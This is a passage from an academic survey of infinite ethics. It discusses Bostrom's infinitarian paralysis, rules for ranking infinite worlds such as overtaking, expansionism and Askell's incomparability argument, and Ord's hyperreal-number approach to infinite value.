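…, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, …

…, −1, 2, −1, 1, −1, …

Neither world has a total value, but the act makes one person better off by 1 and affects nobody else, so the agent should do it.

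Bostrom's first objection is that the agent would have a duty to do good even though this does not increase the total value of the world. This seems to depart only slightly from the fifth premise. In a finite world, the best set of changes always produces the best total, so nothing in ordinary life shows that consequentialists must care about the total.

His second, more serious objection is that current physics may be wrong about how far our influence extends. If there is any chance that an act makes infinitely many people better off by at least some fixed amount and infinitely many others worse off, the expected value of its changes is undefined and the paralysis returns.

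We could exclude effects that travel faster than light to keep an act's effects finite, but if we thought such effects were likely, it would be wrong to ignore the people they harmed. The exclusion might also fail, because influences no faster than light could still reach infinitely many people in some cosmological models, such as one in which the universe is infinite in space and passes through endless cycles.

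This second objection does not depend on how many people exist elsewhere. Someone certain that the universe is finite today could still face it if an act had some chance of starting an infinite future. The causal approach therefore turns Bostrom's problem back into Pascal's Wager. This is still progress, because the existence of distant strangers alone no longer makes every act equal in value.

Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2022) discusses the threat to longtermism, the view that the long-term effects of our acts mostly determine what we should do. According to Knutzen, they argue that several plausible ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds let an agent ignore whatever it cannot affect. Such a theory could keep the practical benefit of the causal approach and still hold that some infinite worlds are better than others.

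### Passing the problem to decision theory

Bostrom argues that decision theory works well with finite values, so the fault lies with the ethical theory that assigns infinite ones. This is his reply to the suggestion that ethicists only have to rank worlds by how good they are, and can use decision theory to work out how to choose.

Defining the right act as the one that actually turns out best would not help, because people have to choose before they know the results. Bostrom gives the example of a would-be murderer whose bullet happens to destroy a tumour that would have killed the victim within three months. The result is good, but almost everyone thinks the shooting was wrong. Likely results must therefore matter somewhere in the theory, which brings back the undefined expectations.

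### Using finite values as a tie-breaker

Even someone who thinks the universe is almost certainly infinite should allow some chance that it is finite. If nothing we do matters in the infinite case, we can choose the act that is best in the finite one. Bostrom turns this thought into what he calls the extended decision rule:

1. For each act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad, and subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep the acts for which this difference is highest.
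2. Among these, choose the act with the highest expected value if the world is finite.

Worlds with both infinite good and infinite bad do not affect either step. If feeding the hungry and committing genocide tie in the first step, the second step favours feeding the hungry, even if the chance of a finite world is one in a billion.

However, the first step has absolute priority, which leads to the fanaticism Bostrom wants to avoid. The rule recommends any act that raises the chance of infinite good, however slightly, even if the act is certain to destroy a million civilisations.

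A defender who hopes that far-fetched possibilities cancel out needs them to cancel exactly, as with Pascal's mugger. Our estimates depend on hunches, analogies and the opinions of various authorities, so they are very unlikely to match exactly. If a hunch decides the choice, the resulting sacrifice looks even less reasonable.

Bostrom considers a more promising defence, that ordinary decency may give us the best chance of bringing about infinite good. Perhaps our descendants will discover how to create infinitely many happy people. Ending hunger seems more likely than genocide to help humanity survive and use such a discovery well. The rule might then require fairly normal behaviour, along with giving us a strong reason to study physics and philosophy.

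This is a reasonable guess about which acts would help, but it is a strange foundation for morality. Genocide would be wrong only because it made a speculative technology less likely, or because the universe might be finite. Most people are far more certain that genocide is wrong than they are of either claim.

### Ignoring infinite possibilities

Bostrom calls rules for ignoring troublesome possibilities "infinity shades". One such rule is to ignore every possibility below some small probability. A sensible threshold must be low enough that we still consider risks such as a meltdown at a particular nuclear reactor. But an infinite universe is more likely than such a meltdown, so we would have to consider that possibility as well.

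Another version ignores infinite worlds however likely they are. This gives normal advice in most cases, but Bostrom describes an exception in which a research council can fund one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford group is studying a theory on which the universe is infinite, and the Cambridge group one on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good, and the Oxford application is slightly stronger.

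A council that ignores infinite worlds must assume that the Oxford theory is false. It would therefore fund Cambridge even if it thought the Oxford theory 99 per cent likely to be true. Choices like this are realistic, so the rule also distorts ordinary decisions.

Combining this version with the causal approach reduces the distortion, because the council would still consider the possibility that the universe is infinite and would ignore only the possibility that it could cause infinite changes. This seems the best of the combinations that give no importance to where people live, although ignoring a possibility because it is inconvenient is still hard to justify.

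### An agent with infinitely many duplicates

An infinite universe may contain infinitely many exact copies of each person, in the same situation and with the same thoughts. If one of them is deciding whether to save a drowning child, so are all the others. Bostrom suggests treating the copies as a single agent, which he calls "YOU". This agent can save infinitely many children, although each copy can save only one.

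This makes value density useful. Suppose each region of some enormous size V contains one copy on average. If every copy saves one child, the density rises by the value of one life divided by V, and if every copy saves two, it rises by twice as much. Both increases are tiny but greater than zero, and the larger one ranks saving two children above saving one, as we would in a finite world.

The proposal fits evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. A person's decision to save the child is evidence that the copies do the same. Causal decision theory considers only what an act brings about, and one copy's decision does not cause another's. Causal decision theorists would need a separate moral reason to judge the copies together, much as some utilitarians judge a rule by what would happen if everyone accepted it.

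Joint choices also reduce fanaticism. Saving a child would be linked to infinitely many rescues, and this link is much stronger than any link to a god or a future technology, so those far-fetched possibilities would have less influence. They would regain it if they offered a higher-order infinity that outranked the first, so Bostrom adds a rule to ignore such infinities.

Treating the copies as one agent does not work with ordinary addition, because the total remains ∞ − ∞ whatever they do. The approach needs value density or something similar, which makes people's locations morally important. Bostrom concludes that every solution has substantial drawbacks, whether or not it treats location as important, and leaves open whether consequentialism is worth saving despite them. He is slightly more hopeful about theories that also forbid acts such as killing and lying, since these prohibitions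 would rule out some of the worst fanatical choices.

### The point of view of the universe

Knutzen thinks the duplicates raise a different problem. If infinitely many regions start in different random states, every finite history that the laws of physics allow will happen somewhere. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in our history, but in another a near-copy of Princip decided not to, and the First World War never began.

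Suppose someone can easily help a woman called Ayumi. Whatever they decide, some of their duplicates will help her duplicates and others will not. Knutzen argues that if two thirds of the person's duplicates help, the laws of physics explain this ratio, and one person's choice doesn't alter it. The choice makes a local difference, but it does not change which histories occur or how common they are.

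Bostrom's proposal for duplicates seems to require that one person's choice can change the share of duplicates who help, but an evidential decision theorist can accept that the share is fixed and still learn about it from their own choice. Suppose they think it equally likely that one third or two thirds of their duplicates help, so the expected share is 1/2. If they regard themselves as a random member of this group, deciding to help raises the expected share to 5/9, and refusing lowers it to 4/9. Helping is therefore good news about infinitely many people, although it doesn't benefit them. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether such news is a reason to act.

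Knutzen grants that we should help Ayumi, and even that some rule for infinite worlds may rank helping her as better, but asks why this should matter from what the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", which gives no special importance to any place. From that point of view, our choice seems only to settle which of the existing histories we are in. Likewise, humanity dies out early in some histories and survives for billions of years in others, so it is unclear why an impartial observer would care which is ours.

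Knutzen concludes that ethics needs a local point of view. A duty to promote value should mean promoting it "around here", which could include everything we can affect. Theories based on respect or love already have a local point of view. For example, a father who learns that other versions of his daughter are crying elsewhere still has just as much reason to comfort his own. Consequentialists could adopt a local point of view too, and Knutzen does not consider the argument decisive against those who refuse.

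The argument is weaker than it first appears, because it relies on the assumption that the value of the universe depends only on which kinds of history occur and how often. Someone who cares impartially about each person can reject this assumption. If nobody helps Ayumi, she is worse off, and another woman's good fortune on a distant planet does not compensate her. An impartial observer can care about her for the same reason as about anyone else, without thinking that her location is special. Consequentialists who believe that only the overall pattern matters cannot give this reply.

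### A physical limit on value

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that infinities are irrelevant to our decisions. They accept that cosmologists still debate whether the whole universe is finite, but say that the part we can reach is finite on all the usual models. They also assume that value either is a feature of the physical world or depends on what physical brains can conceive. If so, there is an upper limit to how much value any decision can change.

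If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times as large after 100,000 years. By then, people could not have spread much beyond the Milky Way. Even if they could immediately turn all its mass into human beings, each producing as much every year as the whole world does now, growth over the 100,000 years would average only about 0.1 per cent a year. Over longer periods, the space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than compound growth at any constant rate.

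Sandberg and Manheim derive a broader limit from the physics of information. They calculate that the region we could reach in 100,000 years could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits. The largest number it could hold in ordinary binary form would have about 3 × 10¹³³ decimal digits. That number is finite, and they argue that the value of our choices must be finite too.

The argument strongly supports Bostrom's third premise, that we can change only a finite amount. It does not show that the whole universe has a finite value, so it helps only if we judge acts by the changes they cause. If we do, it would solve the problem for anyone certain that current physics is right about the limits of our influence.

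Nobody should be certain of that, and Sandberg and Manheim do not claim that the probability of infinite value is zero. They think their physical assumptions are likely enough to settle the matter for practical purposes. But in an expected value calculation, even a tiny chance of an infinite effect can outweigh or cancel everything else. A defender could answer that new physics has usually added limits instead of removing them, and that people with little time cannot investigate every remote possibility. This is good practical advice, but it amounts to ignoring small probabilities and has the same difficulties.

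Infinities could also arise under evidential decision theory, even without new physics, because a person's act could be linked to the choices of infinitely many duplicates. Physics limits what a person can cause, but it doesn't limit what their decision may indicate about people beyond their reach.

The limit is also too high to prevent fanaticism about finite values. A number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits is far larger than a googolplex, which has about 10¹⁰⁰ digits. If the value at stake could be near that large, Pascal's mugger could still make an offer that outweighed every ordinary concern.

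Finally, many philosophers want ethics to cover cases that physics rules out. If a god had to create either an endless heaven or an endless hell, almost everyone would say that heaven was better. A general account of what makes one world better than another should explain this judgement, even though a theory limited to physically possible choices need not.

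## Ranking infinite worlds

Judging an act only by the changes it causes avoids infinitarian paralysis in many cases, but doesn't explain why an endless heaven is better than an endless hell. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for rules that compare two worlds location by location. These rules assume that we know exactly what each world contains, so none of their difficulties come from risk.

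### Pareto and anonymity

An obvious place to start is the Pareto principle, under which a world is better overall if it is better at some locations and worse at none. The following two worlds each repeat their pattern forever.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

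Suppose world A has value 1 at every odd-numbered location and 0 at every even-numbered one, while world B has 0 at locations 4, 8, 12 and so on, and 1 everywhere else. B is better than A at locations 2, 6, 10 and so on, and nowhere worse, so it is better by Pareto. But we can also turn A into B by rearranging its values. The 1s at locations 1, 3, 5, 7, ... move to 1, 2, 3, 5, ..., and the 0s at 2, 4, 6, ... move to 4, 8, 12, ..., with no value left over. Under full anonymity, rearranging values never makes a world better or worse, so A and B are equally good. Pareto and full anonymity therefore contradict each other.

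The usual response is to keep Pareto and require anonymity only for finite rearrangements. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, argues that this is still impartial. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter who benefits if the number of beneficiaries is the same. Full anonymity treats two infinite groups as the same size whenever their members can be paired one to one, but we could instead count one group as larger if it contains all of the other's members and more. The locations with value 1 in B include all those in A and others, so B has more beneficiaries on this measure.

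Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero gave up Pareto instead. Suppose there is a person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero, and person n has well-being n. If everyone gains 1, the list of values is the same as before, shifted by one place. Hamkins and Montero held that worlds with the same structure are equally good, so on their view the gain does not make the world better. This conflicts even with weak Pareto, which says only that a world is better if every location in it is better. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) defend weak Pareto and reject the appeal to structure. Lauwers and Vallentyne seem right when the same people exist in both worlds. The two lists match only if we compare each person with a neighbour, and someone who has gained 1 is better off whatever a neighbour used to have.

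The case is much weaker if the people are different. Peter Vallentyne pointed out that a world where everyone has 1 might contain everybody from a world where everyone has 2, plus a hundred clones of each. It isn't obvious that the world where everyone has 2 is better. Pareto applies only when the two worlds have the same locations, or when we have a good way of matching their locations.

Pareto and finite anonymity together imply that some finite acts matter. In Wilkinson's example, a rescuer in a universe with infinitely many other people can save either one person or five others.

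| Person | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the values of a and b in the second row gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The resulting row is as good as saving five, by finite anonymity, and better than saving one, by Pareto. So saving five is better than saving one.

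But these two principles don't let us weigh a large gain against a small loss. If everyone has 0 and an act gives one person 3 and another −1, no finite rearrangement makes the new world at least as good everywhere. We need some form of addition to compare such worlds.

### Complete rankings and the axiom of choice

In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete, transitive rankings satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity. His proof starts with the comparisons that those principles settle and extends them to all remaining pairs, using a lemma by Edward Szpilrajn. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. The proof shows that a complete ranking exists but doesn't specify how it ranks the remaining pairs.

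A better proof would not remove this defect. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) proved that a complete ranking of this kind cannot be shown to exist using only a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows an endless series of choices made one after another. That axiom is enough for nearly all of economics and classical analysis. Zame also proved that even if such a ranking exists, nobody can explicitly describe it.

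Zame considered the set of all pairs of worlds in which the first is at least as good as the second, and showed that this set can't be measurable. Roughly, this means we can't consistently assign it a volume. But Robert Solovay had constructed a version of set theory in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is measurable. In that version, no complete ranking has the required properties.

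Luc Lauwers (2010) and Ram Sewak Dubey (2011) reached similar results by another route, showing that such a ranking would give us a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that such collections exist, but they don't know how to describe one explicitly. Lauwers's result holds even if every location has a value of 0 or 1.

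Zame also claimed that under any ranking with finite anonymity, neither world is strictly better than the other in almost every pair. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also called *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this is false. They adapted Svensson's proof to get a complete ranking in which one world is strictly better than the other in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems still hold, so this ranking is no easier to use than Svensson's.

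A rule that people can apply must therefore leave some pairs unranked. This is tolerable if the gaps occur only in cases that nobody will face. Wilkinson asks that a rule be able to compare the outcomes of every choice that anyone will actually have to make, a requirement he calls minimal completeness.

### The overtaking criterion

If the locations come in a natural order, such as successive generations, we can add up the differences between two worlds one at a time. The overtaking criterion ranks world x above world y if

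lim inf (n → ∞) of [(x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)] > 0.

This means that, from some generation onwards, the running total of the differences stays above some fixed positive number.

Suppose a policy costs the first generation 5 and gives every later generation 1. Compared with doing nothing, its running total is −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The total is positive from the seventh generation onwards, so the criterion ranks the policy above doing nothing. It also ranks an act that gives one person 3 and another −1 above doing nothing, because the running total is 3 and then stays at 2.

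The overtaking criterion cannot rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the running total of the differences between them keeps returning to zero. The related catching-up criterion, which Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed, makes the first world at least as good if the lim inf of this total is at least 0, and so ranks it higher. Another rule multiplies the value for generation n by δⁿ, where 0 < δ < 1, and ranks one world above another if its sum is higher for every δ close enough to 1. The difference here is δ − δ² + δ³ − …, which equals δ/(1 + δ), or nearly ½, so this rule also favours the first world. It seems odd to prefer either, since swapping each pair of neighbours turns one world into the other.

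As with the Pasadena game, the result can depend on the order in which we add the values. Generations are ordered in time, but people have no such fixed order, since we could list them by age, height or name.

### Expanding regions of space and time

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan (1997) proposed separate principles for locations with and without a natural order. If there is no order, one world is better than another if, starting from any finite set of locations, we can add finitely many others so that it has the greater total value and keeps it whatever finite set of locations we add next. This ranks saving five people above saving one, because adding more people doesn't change the difference once the set includes all six. It gives no ranking if infinitely many locations favour each world by 1, which is sensible if no way of counting them is better than another. *Infinite Utilitarianism*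 supports a stronger version of one of their principles for this case, together with a weakened catching-up criterion.

Places and times do have a natural arrangement. For these, Vallentyne and Kagan start with a bounded region and expand it by the same distance in every direction. Wilkinson's version starts from a single point P and compares the value within distance r. World W₁ is better than W₂ if, for every starting point P, there is some distance beyond which

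Σ (V₁(x) − V₂(x)) > 0,

where the sum includes every point x within distance r of P, and V₁(x) and V₂(x) are the values at x in the two worlds. If the sum is eventually always 0, whatever the starting point, the worlds are equally good.

One of Vallentyne and Kagan's examples has infinitely many happy lives at evenly spaced places along a line. In one world, these lives occur only at time 0. In the other, a new row of them occurs at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. Counting outwards from the middle of the line at time 0 gives these numbers:

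| Distance | Lives if they occur once | Lives if they recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 21 | 148 |
| 100 | 201 | 15,608 |

The total for the recurring lives exceeds the first world's total before distance 3 and stays above it. Other starting points delay this but don't prevent it, so the world with recurring lives is better. Overtaking by time alone would fail here, because the first world's total is already infinite at time 0.

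The rule can fail to rank two worlds that differ only slightly. Wilkinson imagines a family that will celebrate Christmas every year forever and is considering moving house. They would enjoy the celebrations just as much in either house, so the two worlds seem equally good. But if we start counting from the old house, we reach each celebration there slightly before the corresponding one at the new house. The running total for moving is then −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. If we start from the new house, it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the rule gives no ranking.

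Wilkinson therefore strengthens it by multiplying each lead by the distance over which it lasts. One world is better if the sum of these areas grows without limit in its favour, and the worlds are equally good if the sum stays bounded. He says this makes the two houses equal because the intervals shrink fast enough to have a finite total, but their total is infinite. If the houses are one unit apart, the nth interval is √(n² + 1) − n, or about 1/(2n), so the sum is roughly half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The sum grows in favour of staying if we start at the old house and in favour of moving if we start at the new one, so the worlds remain unranked.

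The area rule works better for delays. In another of Wilkinson's examples, a queen can hold an annual festival on one date or half a year later, forever. The first festival would be slightly better if she chose the later date. The running total of value is then much higher with the earlier date for half of every year and slightly higher with the later date for the other half, so the area rule favours the earlier date. A delay of a full year would amount to cancelling the first festival and slightly improving the second, so this result is less strange than it may seem.

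### Persons or times

In 1995, James Cain showed that judging worlds by times can conflict with judging them by people. In one version of his example, infinitely many immortal people stand in a line, all happy at first. Each day, the next person in line becomes unhappy forever. In the opposite world, everyone starts out unhappy, and each day the next person becomes happy forever.

| World | On any day | In any person's life |
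|---|---|---|
| Suffering spreads | finitely many people are unhappy and infinitely many are happy | finitely many happy days, then endless unhappy ones |
| Happiness spreads | finitely many people are happy and infinitely many are unhappy | finitely many unhappy days, then endless happy ones |

Almost anyone would choose to live in the second world, which is better for every person even though the first looks better on every day.

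In *Infinite utility*, Jonsson (2021) gives a version with finite lives and finite totals. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good.

| Person | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 4 | | | 2 |
| 2 | | −8 | 16 | | 8 |
| 3 | | | −32 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | | | | −128 | 128 |
| Total for the period | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | |

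The fourth person gets 256 in period 5, and the pattern continues. Every life is worth living, but every period has a negative total. Pareto over persons ranks this world above one where everyone has 0, and Pareto over times ranks it below.

The case for persons is that well-being matters because it is good for someone, whereas expansionism can favour a world that is better for nobody. In Wilkinson's example, infinitely many dancers stand in a line, and an organiser chooses between two dances. Each dancer would enjoy both equally, but those who enjoy themselves fill every second place in the first dance and every fourth place in the second. Expansionism ranks the first dance higher. Because the first dance's lead grows without limit as we count along the line, expansionism would still rank it higher if it also made a million spectators miserable, which is a very unattractive result.

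Wilkinson accepts this kind of result because he thinks Pareto over persons leads to something worse. If we must let either every second person or every fifth person in an endless line die, letting every fifth person die seems clearly better. He argues that a theory with Pareto over persons cannot rank the two options.

### Askell's argument for incomparability

Wilkinson's argument adapts one that Amanda Askell gave in her 2018 thesis on Pareto principles. Jonsson illustrates it with a clinic that treats one patient a day forever and must choose between two treatments. The first cures each patient with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Suppose the first would lead to future A, in which about nine tenths of patients recover, and the second to future B, in which about a tenth do. The choice affects who is born, so the two futures have no patients in common.

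The argument uses two more possible futures:

- B\* has the same sequence of cures and failures as B, but the clinic treats the patients from A. Since B has infinitely many cures, we can put all the patients who recover in A on days with a cure, along with one who doesn't. The rest fill the days with a failure. One person is better off than in A and nobody is worse off.
- A\* has the same sequence as A, but the clinic treats the patients from B. We arrange them so that one person who recovers in B no longer does, and everyone else has the same result.

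By Pareto over persons, B\* is better than A, and B is better than A\*. Suppose that A is better than B. The pair A\* and B\* differs from the pair A and B only in who the patients are, so A\* should be better than B\*. Then B is better than A\*, A\* is better than B\*, and B\* is better than A. If "better than" is transitive, B is better than A, which contradicts the assumption.

Supposing that B is better, or that the two are equally good, leads to a similar contradiction. Askell concludes that such worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The argument applies to most pairs of worlds in which infinitely many people do well and infinitely many do badly.

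We could rank A above B if we denied that B\* and A\* are possible. Parfit held that a child conceived more than about a month earlier or later would have been a different person. The rearrangements move some patients by thousands of years, so on his view they could not happen. But this response makes ethics depend on a fact about human reproduction, and Jonsson notes that millions of people believe in reincarnation.

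Jonsson's own proposal is to compare "people at times", such as the patient the clinic treats on day 400, whoever that turns out to be. These locations exist in both futures and have a natural order, so an order-based rule can rank A above B. The value at each location is that of a whole life, so the world in the last table comes out better than one where everyone has 0. The idea fits how we usually think about future people. A government deciding whether to use up a natural resource would not normally excuse itself by saying that the people who suffer later would otherwise never have been born.

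The proposal has a drawback when the same people could live at different times. Askell imagines a freezer with infinitely many embryos and an island with room for one person at a time. Life on the island is worth 0 in odd-numbered periods and 1 in even-numbered ones. Some changes to the order in which people live there would make one person better off and nobody worse off. Jonsson's view ranks the old and new orders as equally good, because whoever lives in a given period does equally well in both. He is willing to accept this. He doesn't work out what to do when a choice changes how many people exist or when they are born, so the proposal covers only some of the cases a general theory would need to rank.

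### Observers in relative motion

Physics also raises a problem for expansionism. To expand a region equally in space and time, we need to know how far apart events are, but observers moving at different speeds disagree about this. They can also disagree about which of two events comes first. No experiment can show that one observer is at rest and the other is moving.

In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson gives the example of Erid, a planet where equally happy people are born at regular intervals forever. A visiting spacecraft would slightly change Erid's speed without affecting anyone's life, so it should not matter whether the spacecraft visits.

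Suppose that one person is born each year and that the visit would set Erid moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Time is measured in years and distance in light years. For an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, the nth birth on that planet is at distance n from the start. Time passes more slowly on the moving planet, so the nth birth happens after 5n/3 years at a place 4n/3 light years away. Its distance from the start is √((5n/3)² + (4n/3)²), or about 2.13n. Within distance 100, there are 100 births if Erid is undisturbed and only 46 if it moves, so expansionism ranks the undisturbed world higher. An observer on the moving planet would get the opposite numbers and rank the moving world higher. Any difference in speed produces the same disagreement.

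If each observer uses their own measurements, an agent could make an outcome better by speeding up. If we require all observers to agree, we get no ranking even in this simple case. Frank Arntzenius discusses a third option, which he credits to Cian Dorr. It uses regions bounded by the paths of light between an earlier event and a later one. All observers agree about these regions, but they would start with different pairs of events.

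A better option is to use a measure that is the same for everyone. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, all observers agree on

s² = d² − t²,

where d is the distance between two events in space and t is the time between them. Regions based on s treat the two versions of Erid equally. But they stretch out forever along the paths of light, so a single region can contain infinite value.

Wilkinson's solution relies on the fact that an act can affect only places that light could reach from it. He starts the expansion from a point in the agent's past. If this point is in the same place as the act but τ years earlier, t − d is at least τ for everything the act can affect. Since t² − d² = (t − d)(t + d), t + d is at most k²/τ for everything the act can affect within a region where t² − d² is at most k². That part of the region is therefore finite, and should contain only a finite difference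 in value. One world is better than another if some starting point gives it a finite lead that lasts and no starting point gives the other such a lead.

This deals with the simplest form of the problem, since gravity curves spacetime and the real universe therefore needs a more complicated measure. Wilkinson thinks his method works for most realistic kinds of curvature but doesn't prove it. He also concedes that the simple rule can produce intransitive rankings, and he would fix this with his earlier area rule.

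### Finite improvements and endless effects

All of these rules weaken the case for infinitarian paralysis, because they can rank worlds whose total value isn't finite. If an act saves a child and changes nothing else, the resulting world is better according to Pareto, however many people live elsewhere. If an act helps some people and harms others, but affects only finitely many, overtaking and expansionism give the same ranking as adding up the changes.

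However, few real acts change just one thing. In an example from Hilary Greaves, helping someone across a road delays a few drivers. One of them gets home slightly later and conceives a different child, who then affects the lives of others. If humanity or its successors last forever, these effects may never end.

Wilkinson models an act that saves k lives and then causes an endless series of random changes, each as likely to be good as bad. As we count outwards, the act's lead over not acting starts at k and moves up and down at random. However large k is, the lead will return to zero infinitely many times with probability 1. Basic expansionism therefore can't rank saving a million people above letting them die.

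Wilkinson argues that the area rule solves this too, because the total area is very unlikely to stay within any fixed limits, but this doesn't show that the area will keep the same sign. After n changes, the area is typically around n^1.5 in size. After 100n changes, it is about a thousand times larger, so later changes can easily reverse its sign. This is true again at 10,000n changes and so on, so with probability 1 the area will keep switching between large positive and large negative values, and the worlds remain unranked. The area rule therefore fails Wilkinson's own test of minimal completeness if ordinary acts have such effects.

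Our effects might not go on forever, because the part of the universe we can affect may well be finite. If they do, ranking the outcomes is not enough to guide ordinary choices. Jonsson and Martin Peterson pointed out that, if Askell's conclusion is right, a treatment that cures nine patients in ten has zero probability of leading to a better world than the alternative, even though it is surely the one to choose.

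## Hyperreal numbers as infinite values

The overtaking criterion can rank two endless futures, but it doesn't give either a value. In September 2025, Toby Ord released *Evaluating the Infinite*, which proposes giving each infinite total its own number. Ord thinks the trouble comes from using a number system with only one positive infinity, which makes all infinitely good things tie. He replaces it with the hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. These include infinitely many infinite numbers, and adding 1 to any of them gives a larger one.

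### Building the numbers

We can represent a hyperreal number by an endless sequence of real numbers. The number 5 is 5, 5, 5, … and the infinite number that Ord calls ω (omega) is 1, 2, 3, … We add and multiply sequences place by place, so ω + 1 is 2, 3, 4, …, which exceeds ω at every place and is therefore larger. A million is less than ω, because 1, 2, 3, … exceeds a million at all but finitely many places. Dividing 1 by ω gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but less than every positive real number.

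It is harder to decide which number the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … represents. We can't treat it as a new number different from both 0 and 1, because multiplying it term by term by 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives zero, and in ordinary arithmetic the product of two nonzero numbers is never zero.

A free ultrafilter settles all such cases at once. It labels some sets of places "large", and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set. The labels must follow these rules:

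- A set that leaves out only finitely many places is large.
- For any set of places, either that set or the set of all other places is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The places that two large sets have in common form a large set.

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 if the set of odd places counts as large, and 0 otherwise. Many ultrafilters satisfy the rules, but nobody can write one down, and proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice.

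The hyperreals obey the transfer principle. Any first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals, where a first-order statement is roughly one about all numbers or some number, but not about sets of numbers. Half of any positive hyperreal is therefore less than the whole, even if the number is infinite.

### Adding up an endless stream

To add up a series, Ord treats the sequence of its partial sums as a hyperreal number, instead of asking whether the sums approach a limit.

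| Values | Partial sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | 2^ω − 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | 1 − 1/2^ω |

With hyperreal totals, Bostrom's immortal person is exactly twice as well off with two units of well-being a day as with one, and losing a unit on a single day lowers the total by exactly 1. If a series converges in the ordinary sense, its hyperreal total differs from its ordinary sum by at most an infinitesimal, which we can round off.

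Hyperreals can also distinguish between streams with the same ordinary long-run average, such as the first and third streams in the table, which both average 1. If we instead divide the hyperreal totals by ω, the third stream's average is 1 − 1/ω, because the one bad day lowers it.

Some infinite totals are smaller than any fixed fraction of ω, and Ord calls these lesser infinities. If only days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are good, the total is √ω, rounded down. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could live forever by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between equal periods of activity. People usually take such a future to be as good as one without the hibernation. Ord estimates the value of the future with hibernation at around log ω, infinitely less than the value of a life that is good all the time.

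Economists often avoid infinite totals by discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Ord objects to this for the same reason he objects to bounded utility. Assuming that humanity will die out doesn't always avoid infinite totals either. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between zero and 1 per cent. Each possible risk gives a future of finite expected length, but the average over all of them is infinite because the lowest risks give such long futures.

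### Earlier proposals

Ord suggested this approach to Bostrom in 2004, and a version of it appeared in Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics*. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (Pivato 2008) independently develops it in detail for endless streams of utility. Pivato's ranking is complete, satisfies Pareto and doesn't discount the future. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey 2024) includes hyperreal criteria in its survey of positive results in the field.

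Lehmann had used hyperreal utilities for single outcomes, with a different rule for comparing them. Under this rule, a positive utility x counts as definitely larger than y only if (x − y)/x is more than an infinitesimal. In one of his examples, someone enters a lottery for a week in Hawaii and doesn't care whether the losers get a free magazine. If the holiday is infinitely better than the magazine, the rule makes the lotteries with and without the magazine equally good.

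Hyperreal numbers solve Bostrom's problem of infinitarian paralysis only if we let infinitesimal proportions count. If the world is worth an infinite hyperreal ω and someone adds one unit of value, the difference as a fraction of the new total is 1/(ω + 1), which is infinitesimal. A rule that ignored such proportions would bring back the paralysis.

### Hyperreal values for gambles

Expected utility with hyperreal values is calculated just as it is with real numbers when there are finitely many outcomes. In *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, Durham and Pruss describe a lifeguard choosing between a 99 per cent chance of saving ten swimmers and a 1 per cent chance of saving one other. If each person's value is ∞, both attempts have the same expected value. If each person is worth some infinite hyperreal M, the first attempt is worth 9.9M and the second 0.01M. Durham and Pruss admit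 that the choice of M is somewhat arbitrary, and that gambles with infinitely many outcomes raise "significant technical challenges".

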